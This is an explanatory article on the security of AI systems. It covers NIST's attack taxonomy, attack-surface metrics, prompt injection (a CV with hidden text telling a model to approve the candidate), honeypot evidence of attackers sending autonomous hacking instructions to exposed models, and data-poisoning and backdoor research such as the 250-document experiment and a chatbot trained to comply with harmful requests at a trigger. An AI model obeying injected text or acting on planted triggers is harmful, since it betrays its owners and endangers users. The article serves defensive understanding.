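# The security attack surface of AI systems: integrity, availability and denial of service in judging trustworthiness

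## What is being protected, and from whom

The security of AI systems is the work of keeping them correct and usable while somebody tries to make them fail. Most of its vocabulary comes from computer security, which grew up around networks and databases. The rest comes from adversarial machine learning, a younger field that studies attacks on the way models learn statistical patterns from data. That field goes back at least to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms by giving it fake network traffic to learn from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2024 a single preprint server held more than 11,000 papers on the subject from the years since 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy of attacks in March 2025 to give security engineers and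 machine-learning researchers a common language, since they often use different words for the same thing. A hospital or a bank asks about attacks because it wants to know whether it can rely on a system, which is the concern of the wider frameworks for trustworthy AI.

### The parts of an AI system and its life

An AI system is a trained model together with the data, software, hardware, tools and people that an organisation relies on to build and use it. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training.

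A predictive system takes an input and returns a category or a number, such as whether an email is spam or the likely price of a house. Its builders usually collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's weights to minimize a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. They check the model on examples it has not seen, then deploy it on live inputs. Some builders later retrain the model on data from live use, so outsiders who can influence that data can also influence training.

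A generative system produces content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data. The developer of a large language model first pre-trains it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of sample answers and of human judgements about which answer is better. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development. A company that buys a chatbot may therefore depend on a model developer it has no contract with, and on people who wrote web pages and are unknown to all of these organisations.

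Application builders usually add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before whatever a user types. Many also add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and copies them into the model's input. The model then receives the builder's instructions, the user's question and documents that may come from strangers as one run of text, with no separate channel for commands. This allows prompt injection, in which a language model treats text as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one.

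An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The model's output specifies a function to run, such as a web search or a piece of code. The program runs it and includes the result in the model's next input. A wrong answer from a chatbot misinforms a reader, but an agent can act on a wrong answer, for example by deleting a file, before anyone has read it.

### Assets, weaknesses and risk

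An asset is anything that somebody has reason to protect. NIST includes tangible things such as hardware and intangible ones such as data, software, a capability or a reputation, and leaves stakeholders to decide what each is worth. For AI, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study on testing AI for the US Air Force, lists the availability and integrity of the system's output, the integrity of its model, data and software, and the confidentiality of the model and its training data.

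For an email spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail, the asset is a usable inbox. NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The filter's weakness is that strangers write part of its training data, and this is true even if its code has no faults. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, fits such cases better. It covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, and it lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes.

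*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a threat as a potential for violation of security, a definition that InterPARES Trust reproduces in its terminology database. Spammers profit when their mail gets through, so they are a threat even before they send any. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality, so a failed attempt is still an attack. In the same glossary, an attacker acts with malicious intent. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, uses "adversary" for individuals, groups, organisations and governments, including those that so far only intend harm.

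ND-ISAC, a body through which American defence firms share threat information, quotes NIST's definition of risk as the extent to which a possible event threatens somebody, typically as a function of the harm it would do and its likelihood. A targeting system that is rarely attacked may therefore carry more risk than a spam filter that is attacked often but suffers little damage each time. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because the answer depends on the use.

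Estimating risk requires a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. What they can reach depends on the attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or take data from it. The wording of these definitions is not fixed, and NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to treat its entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions, except some taken directly from statutes and regulations.

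### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally sorts harm by whether it affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information stays with those who have a right to it. For the correctness and availability of an AI system, it matters mainly because a breach can help an attacker carry out other attacks. In model extraction, for example, an attacker sends a model many queries, uses the answers to build a working imitation, and can then practice attacks on it. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often preparation for further attacks, since an attacker who knows a model's architecture and weights can mount more powerful ones.

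Integrity has two senses that are easily confused. The older one, artefact integrity, means that nobody has altered the data, code or weights without authority. The taxonomy instead defines an integrity violation by the system's behaviour, as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective. Behavioural integrity can fail while every file remains untouched, as when someone alters an object in front of a camera. Artefact integrity can also fail before the system misbehaves. An attacker may alter a model to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and until then the model can behave exactly as its owner wants.

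NIST's *availability* entry, quoting a US statute, defines availability as timely and reliable access to information and the use of it. The taxonomy uses the term availability breakdown when an attacker deliberately disrupts other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Such an attack is commonly called denial of service, whether the attacker floods the system, exhausts it or makes it refuse legitimate work.

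Availability requires a system to be reliable as well as responsive. In 2008 researchers designed an attack on a spam filter using spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter that trains on these messages learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The attack doesn't slow the server, but Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack on availability because indiscriminate damage to a model effectively prevents its use. Poisoning that corrupts the model's answers on a few chosen inputs counts as an integrity violation. The boundary between the two is not firm, because some poisoning attacks affect an entire subpopulation of inputs, and the people whose inputs belong to it have in practice lost the service.

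### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life when the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the attacker's goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, the field's usual name for breaches of confidentiality. For generative systems, they add misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. A single technique can serve several goals, and prompt injection appears under all four.

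For predictive systems the taxonomy lists six capabilities.

| Capability | What it allows | Attacks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or changing some of the training examples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | Changing the weights, for example by planting a trigger | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Altering the inputs that reach the deployed model | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
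| Label limit | Supplying training examples without choosing their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or a library it depends on | Backdoors, particularly where an outside firm does the training |
| Query access | Sending inputs and reading the outputs | Black-box evasion, model extraction, attacks that drive up delay and energy use |

Unlike the other entries, "label limit" describes a power that the attacker lacks. It is included because it matches a common situation. Anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspected malware, but antivirus tools label the file as harmful or harmless for the training set.

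Generative systems have a shorter list of attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control is the ability to change a web page or document that the system will read while running. It reflects a difference between the two kinds of system, since a language model's input may come from several parties at once, and the attacker may be a third party the victim has never dealt with.

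Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case to see how a system and its defences hold up against the worst adversary. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and works through the same interface as ordinary users. Vassilev and colleagues regard these attacks as the most practical. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

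These labels can be used inconsistently. Someone who downloads a model with openly published weights, but has no access to its training data, is a grey-box attacker by the strict definition, yet the same document elsewhere refers to "ready white-box access" to such models. When a developer reports that a model withstood a grey-box attack, it is worth finding out which parts the attacker could see.

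The taxonomy also has deliberate limits. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platform (a stolen password, an unpatched server) to ordinary cybersecurity, although the National Academies committee judged that these traditional threats often dominate the new ones. It separates a system's own user from an outsider but otherwise does little to sort attackers by identity, so a threat model has to specify who they are. NIST announced plans for annual updates, but the March 2025 text by Vassilev and colleagues is still the listed edition, and an error noted in June 2025 has not yet been corrected.

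### Faults with and without an attacker

Systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. Consider a car that reads road signs with a camera.

Reliability is the ability to keep performing over time under expected conditions. A camera used to read road signs becomes less reliable as its lens wears and gathers dirt over the years. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions shift, such as when fog makes the images look unlike anything in the training data. (In adversarial machine learning, "robustness" often means the ability to withstand attacks, for which "adversarial robustness" is the clearer term.) Even when the camera works and the weather is clear, somebody can paint marks on a stop sign so that the model takes it for a speed limit sign. This is a security problem because a person chose the marks to cause that error.

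The last case is a server that sends the car its map updates. An attacker floods it with requests until it stops answering. This is also a security matter, this time an attack on availability. The server might fail in the same way without an attacker if ten thousand drivers asked for directions after a football match.

Safety is a separate question in all of these cases, because it concerns harm to people or property, whatever the cause. Fog can cause deaths without any attack. A flood of requests that takes a music service offline is a security incident, but it has no safety consequence.

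The National Academies committee put deliberate and accidental causes under one heading, "AI corruption", which covers heavy rain on a sensor as well as a break-in at the server. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The broad term suits operators, who seldom know the cause when a system fails. For an assessment, there is a strong argument for the narrower view, because attackers adapt. An engineer can estimate from past records how often fog will obscure a camera, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail, uses it repeatedly, and changes method once a defence appears. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs gives little warning of such attacks.

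### An invented example: the triage assistant

In this fictional example, a hospital emergency department uses an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Every component is of an ordinary kind.

The process starts in the ambulance, where a paramedic types the patient's age, symptoms, blood pressure and what the family said into a tablet. The notes travel over the mobile network to the hospital's record system, where a program assembles the input for a large language model from four sources: a system prompt written by the firm that supplies the assistant, the paramedic's notes, the list of patients already waiting, and passages from a store of clinical guidelines. A search program picks the passages that match the symptoms. Some guidelines come from the websites of national medical bodies and others from hospital staff, several of whom can edit the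 store.

An outside developer pre-trained the model. The supplier then fine-tuned it on records of the hospital's past emergency visits, using the urgency grades that senior doctors gave at the time as labels. The supplier repeats the fine-tuning every three months with new records. The model runs on graphics processors in a commercial data centre, which the hospital shares with the supplier's other customers.

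The model returns an urgency grade and a two-line reason for each patient. Grading is a predictive task, although a generative model performs it. A screen at the triage desk shows the patients in order, and the nurse on duty can move anyone up or down. The supplier will train the next version on records that include the nurse's changes.

The assistant is also an agent with one tool, which books CT scans. When the notes and guidelines indicate a scan, the model fills in a request with the patient's number, the type of scan and a time, and the booking software reserves a slot on one of the department's two CT scanners. No one has to confirm the booking. A radiographer can cancel it but sees it only when it appears on the day's schedule.

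Before the assistant arrived, nurses graded patients with a paper protocol. The department still keeps copies at the desk.

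## Why the attack surface of an AI system is large

Computer scientists who wanted to measure attack surfaces defined a system's attack surface as the subset of its resources that an attacker can use to cause damage. A well-written login page is part of the attack surface because anyone can send it data, while badly written code that no outsider can reach is not.

### Counting attack opportunities

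*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of the bugs in its code or the vulnerability reports about it. The count was meant to compare two versions of the same system, so it has no meaning as an absolute score.

Jeannette Wing later developed the idea into a fuller metric with Pratyusa Manadhata. It sorts resources into three kinds. Methods are the functions through which data enters or leaves the system. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as an open network port. Data items are stored things, such as files, through which an attacker can pass data in or get it out. Each resource then receives a ratio of damage potential to effort. A function that runs with an administrator's privileges has a higher damage potential than one that runs with an ordinary user's, and effort depends on the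 access rights an attacker must first obtain. The measurement consists of three sums:

attack surface = (Σ damage ÷ effort for methods, Σ damage ÷ effort for channels, Σ damage ÷ effort for data items)

An invented clinic has a web form for appointment requests. The form saves each request, and a clerk logs in, reads it and books a time. The clinic then adds a language model that reads each request, consults the clinic's written guidance and runs the booking function itself. In the count below, damage is 1 if an attacker can affect only their own request and 3 if they can affect other patients. Effort is 1 if anyone on the internet can use the resource and 3 if the attacker first needs a staff login or similar inside access.

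| Resource | Kind | Ordinary form | Form with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting a request | Method | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Booking or cancelling an appointment | Method | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |
| Generating text on the model server | Method | absent | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| Public web connection | Channel | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Connection to the model server | Channel | absent | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
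| Stored requests | Data item | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Guidance that the model reads | Data item | absent | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| Model weights | Data item | absent | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| **Attack surface** | | **(2, 1, 1)** | **(5, 2, 3)** |

The booking function changes the most, although its code is the same. Before, only someone with a login could run it. Now a stranger's text goes into the model, and the model's output runs the function, so the effort score drops from 3 to 1. If the clinic made a clerk confirm every booking, the function's entry would return to 1 and the total would be (3, 2, 3).

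An effort score of 1 probably overstates the danger, since the attacker still has to find wording that leads the model to make a harmful booking. If the score should be 2, the booking function contributes 1.5 and the methods add up to 3.5. The metric derives effort from access rights, but these don't determine how hard it is to mislead a model, so an assessor has to guess the score or attack the system to find out.

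### Training data and inputs

The general argument that AI systems have a large attack surface rests on six premises, about training data, inputs, instructions, weights, serving software and tools. Some premises are stronger than others, and some apply only to certain kinds of system.

Vassilev and colleagues observe that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses. A training set is often a list of labels and links, with the pictures or pages stored on other people's servers. Whoever runs one of those servers can change the content after whoever compiled the list has checked it. The developer's network defences can't prevent this because the change happens outside the developer's network.

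Most ordinary programs also contain work by strangers, because they rely on libraries that other people wrote. But a developer can keep a library at a fixed version and read its code, while there is no comparable way to see how one web page affected a model. The premise that strangers supply the training data is weaker for a small model that a firm trains on its own records. An attacker who can reach the training data also can't necessarily steer the model with it, and poisoning experiments have to establish how much bad data that takes.

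Nobody can list all the inputs an AI system might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token messages has about 470 digits. A plain text box in ordinary software also accepts more strings than anyone could test, but a programmer can make a date field reject everything except dates, and can read the code to see which kinds of input lead to which action. A neural network contains no list of which inputs lead to which action. Mathematical proofs about its behavior are possible in principle, but Vassilev and colleagues report that the methods take a great deal of computation and need more research before they can handle today's large models.

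Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it. Finding that prompt may take more effort than the attack is worth. They accept this and still recommend testing before release, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers.

Owners can narrow the inputs too. In the triage assistant, the field for blood pressure could accept only numbers in a plausible range. The field for what the family said can't be restricted this way without defeating its purpose. Adding other kinds of input, such as images or sound, tends to make a system more vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on one kind of input can compromise the model while the others remain intact. A model that receives the same information in two forms may therefore not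 notice when they disagree.

### Instructions and weights

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the problem with instructions in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases.

SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for data such as a surname, and a poorly written program passes it to the database as part of a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the surname so that the database never runs the surname as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent protection because they receive the builder's instructions and a stranger's document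 as a single sequence of text. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview.

Developers can partly protect a model against prompt injection by training it to give priority to its builder's instructions, and application builders can help by marking outside text as data. David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely to succeed. But he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

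This is a judgement about present designs, and a different architecture might one day separate the two kinds of text. It does not apply to image classifiers or credit-scoring models, which take no instructions. For the language models that organisations use today, it seems the best supported of the six premises, because it follows from how the models work and does not depend on the number of recorded attacks.

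A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and an auditor can't inspect them for malicious instructions the way a programmer inspects source code. Vassilev and colleagues note that a planted behaviour can survive later safety training. Theorists have also described backdoors that are impossible to detect, though whether anyone could use them in practice is unsettled. Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it will run on cheaper hardware, and researchers have produced a model that appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after this compression.

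Source code is easier to inspect, but people often overlook flaws in it. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to various language models. Anyone could read its code, but its developers still released versions that let a caller run commands on the server. They fixed the flaw in April 2026.

An owner can use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that a file of weights is the one the developer published. This establishes artefact integrity, although the published file may have been bad from the start. Relatively few parties can alter the weights, chiefly the developer's staff, the sites that distribute the model and anyone who breaks into the systems of either. The weights therefore add few entry points, but an attacker who alters them could affect every user of the model.

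### Serving software, accelerators and tools

An AI model depends on software that loads it onto a processor, queues requests and returns results. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own monitoring tools. One of these, Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, reports how busy each processor is and how much memory it is using. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, on which anyone could reach this tool over the internet without logging in. Hundreds of them were at risk from a flaw that let an outsider exhaust the tool's resources and crash it. The operators would then be unable to monitor their processors, and other work on the same machine might slow down. Nvidia has released a fix.

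DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment that the UK's technology ministry commissioned from an accounting firm and a university, offers a usable test, under which a weakness is an AI vulnerability only if it would not exist without the AI. By that test, the Nvidia and LiteLLM flaws are ordinary software vulnerabilities. Researchers who study models therefore have a reason to leave such flaws to others, but a hospital that buys an AI system still acquires them and has to install the fixes.

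Agents enlarge the attack surface because they can act on a model's mistakes before anyone has read them. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who misleads the model can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, so a false entry can affect their work long after the text that caused it is gone.

The attack surface depends heavily on what the tools are allowed to do. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. The triage assistant breaks this rule, because anyone who can edit the guideline store can influence CT bookings that nobody has to confirm.

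Some real deployments appear to break it as well. Many companies connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that TrendAI, a security company, found more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP switched on, though outsiders can't necessarily break into a gateway they can reach. In some deployments, the tools ran under the same cloud account as the gateway, so an attacker who took over the gateway could obtain credentials for several connected services. TrendAI sells protection against such attacks and published the figures in a forecast for 2027.

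### The case that attackers prefer simple means

A long list of entry points is of little use if attackers ignore most of them. Much research on attacking models relies on gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, to find the most damaging change. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks.

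In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found no incident that stemmed from gradients or from inputs of the kind researchers compute. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training set. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been familiar for decades.

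They had two further reasons for doubt. The first was that most papers test attacks on a single model, whereas an attacker on Facebook has to get past several layers of spam detection, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The second was that researchers usually measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries it takes, which leaves out the attacker's time and expertise. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

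Others have made similar arguments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. The cases it found doubtful include attacks that would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted and demonstrations by academics who meant no harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that look for intruders on a network. Outsiders can't see the gradients of such a system or query it freely, and they can't alter one feature of network traffic without disturbing others.

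In the phishing study, however, the researchers looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Incident databases have a similar problem, because victims can report only what they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this, and their closing answer was "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

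An attack may also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. Now that language models are widely used, a simple tactic can itself be an attack on the model. The hidden sentence in David C's CV, for example, requires no mathematics or access to the recruiter's system.

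### Attacks on exposed AI servers in 2025 and 2026

DSIT's 2024 assessment reported that real cases were scarce. Security companies have since collected a good deal of evidence, mainly through internet scans and honeypots (decoy servers that record what attackers do).

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports on decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. The decoys recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026, none of which harmed a real service. Most were reconnaissance, with 80,469 coming from two internet addresses during eleven days from 28 December. The operators tried the names of more than 73 models and sent harmless messages, most often "hi", apparently to find badly configured servers that would give them free use of commercial models. GreyNoise attributes this to professionals because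 both addresses had previously been used to exploit known software flaws. It says a second campaign, which tried to make servers connect to outside machines, was probably the work of security researchers or people hunting for bug rewards.

A decoy run by Symantec, another security company, received even more requests, over 127,000 in total. Most of these were also attempts to find models, try stolen access keys or locate configuration files. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a much more ambitious attempt, in which an automated attack tool sent the decoy its complete working instructions, as if the decoy were a real model that would carry them out. The model was supposed to find new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.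 The model's owner would have paid for the computing. Symantec's researchers said that none of the individual techniques was new.

Honeypots show what attackers attempt. Researchers scan the internet to learn how many real systems are open to them. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check at the web connection, though some of the others may check callers in a different way.

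*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but requires no login. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use the models, copy them or add new ones. In a November 2026 scan, the security company Rapid7 checked the lists of models on 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). On 3,091 servers, the list contained marker names that strangers seem to have left, some of which included the server's own address. A marker shows that somebody got in and could change things, but not that they did any damage.

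The clearest evidence of damage is a campaign that Lumen, a US network company, had tracked since April 2026. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the attackers installed mining software on over 3,400 servers, most of which appeared to be running outdated versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The attackers probably got into LiteLLM through the flaw described above, in which two of the gateway's functions ran a command without checking the caller's role. CISA added that flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited in June, two months after the fix. The same campaign also hit a PDF converter and a platform for storing source code, so its targets were not limited to AI software.

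Agent software has had similar problems. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building agents, less than a day after its disclosure in March 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), which reproduces CISA's entry, classes the flaw as code injection combined with a missing login check. CISA listed it on 25 March and set 8 April as the deadline for action. An organisation that installs updates once a month would have been too late for both the first attacks and the deadline. Connectors have also been attacked. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by the cloud security company Wiz recorded live attacks on MCP servers and LiteLLM, including credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and prompt injection.

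Apruzzese and colleagues were largely right about attackers' methods. These attackers looked for servers without a login and for flaws that already had a fix, and the reports contain no sign that they computed a gradient. AI systems are still worthwhile targets because they offer expensive processors and stored credentials, and criminals went after both. Few of the recorded attackers seem to have cared what answers the models gave. Even so, mining cryptocurrency on a hospital's processors would leave less capacity for its patients, and a stranger who can add models to a server could interfere with its output.

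This evidence covers only part of the attack surface. A decoy server can't record that someone has altered a road sign or edited a web page that a developer will later use for training. The reports provide strong evidence for the premise about serving software, moderate evidence for the one about tools, and almost none about training data or weights.

### What "large" means

The metric helps separate three things people mean by a large attack surface. More entry points add terms to the sums. Weaker boundaries between parts of the system reduce the effort an attacker needs, which is the denominator of each ratio. Greater damage per entry raises the numerator.

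AI systems tend to have more entry points. The clinic's form went from four resources to eight. Growth in entry points is also the easiest kind to reverse, since many of the servers in the scans were open only because somebody had changed a setting or forgotten to add a login. The owner can also largely control the damage per entry. TrendAI's worst case depends on tools that share an account with the gateway, and the owner could give them separate accounts.

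Weak boundaries are harder to deal with because no setting makes a language model keep instructions and data apart. An owner who wants a firm boundary has to build it outside the model, for instance by having a clerk confirm each booking. In the triage assistant, the most worrying attack route runs from an edited guideline through the model to a CT scanner, and it would remain even if the supplier had installed every update and closed every port.

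Other AI systems have a much smaller attack surface. An image classifier that runs on an isolated machine and shows its results to a radiologist takes no instructions and has no tools. Someone might still have tampered with its training data or weights, but its attack surface could well be smaller than that of the hospital's email server.

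## Tampering with data, weights and components

Artefact integrity and behavioural integrity need different kinds of evidence. Artefact integrity is easier to check because cryptography offers exact tests for it.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Owners can compare their copy's fingerprint with the one the developer published, but an attacker who can replace the file on a download site may also be able to replace the published fingerprint. Many developers therefore add a digital signature. They sign the fingerprint with a private key that they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

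### A correctly signed model with a backdoor

Suppose the developer of the triage assistant's language model collects training text from the web, where somebody has planted pages that teach a model to give the lowest urgency grade whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer trains the model on this text and signs the weights, and the supplier downloads the file. Both the supplier and the hospital find the signature valid, but the model still puts a patient whose notes contain the phrase at the bottom of the list.

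Nothing in this case clearly breaches artefact integrity. The person who wrote the web pages had the right to edit them, the developer's copy matches what was on the web, and the weights are exactly what the training run produced. Conversely, if an engineer saves the same weights in another file format, the fingerprint no longer matches, although the model gives the same answers as before.

Signing is still worthwhile because it exposes any change made between the developer and the hospital. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the supplier can also use a record of which signed version runs where to find every affected customer. But a signature gives no assurance about anything that happened before the developer signed.

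### How bad data changes a model

A training algorithm works through the data in small batches. For each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answers closer to the examples, whether the examples are true or false. The effect of a bad example therefore depends largely on how many good examples move the same weights in the opposite direction.

NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors. Availability poisoning makes the model's answers worse in general. For example, someone with access to the hospital's old records might change urgency grades at random. If they change the grades in 100 out of 10,000 chest pain cases, the 9,900 correct grades will outweigh the wrong ones and the model will barely change. The attacker therefore needs to corrupt a sizeable share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats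 the loss of general quality as a function of that share. Damage on this scale is fairly easy to notice, because the model does worse on ordinary tests.

Targeted poisoning affects a few inputs or a single topic. The attacker has to outweigh only the good examples on that topic, which may be scarce. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) took The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that would be one million tokens, or about eight or nine novels. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers in this experiment increased by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A buyer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed this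 modest increase. Alber and colleagues also counted medical terms in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up most often, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest terms, so the data would probably contain little to contradict a false claim about an uncommon drug.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text, such as an odd string of characters. Each poisoned document contains the trigger followed by the behaviour the attacker wants, known as the payload. The model learns to link the two because this helps it predict the poisoned documents. Clean documents seldom contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link, however many there are. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger either, so it won't reveal the backdoor.

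### The 250-document experiment

This mechanism suggests that the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (mostly weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found used computing power most efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

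The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. A document usually began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test each trained model, they had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

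The poisoned training data made the model respond with gibberish to any prompt containing the trigger, so this was a denial-of-service attack.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two assumptions can be compared.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Documents that sufficed | Their share of the tokens |
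|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be safer, because the number of poisoned documents needed would grow nearly 22-fold from the first row to the last. Getting 155,000 documents into a training set would take a major effort, whereas one person could write 250. The poisoned documents also become harder for a defender to find as the training set grows. If clean documents were about as long as poisoned ones, one document in every 29,000 would be poisoned in the smallest model's training set, and one in every 620,000 in the largest model's.

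The pattern held in two further tests. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Increasing the chatbot's clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

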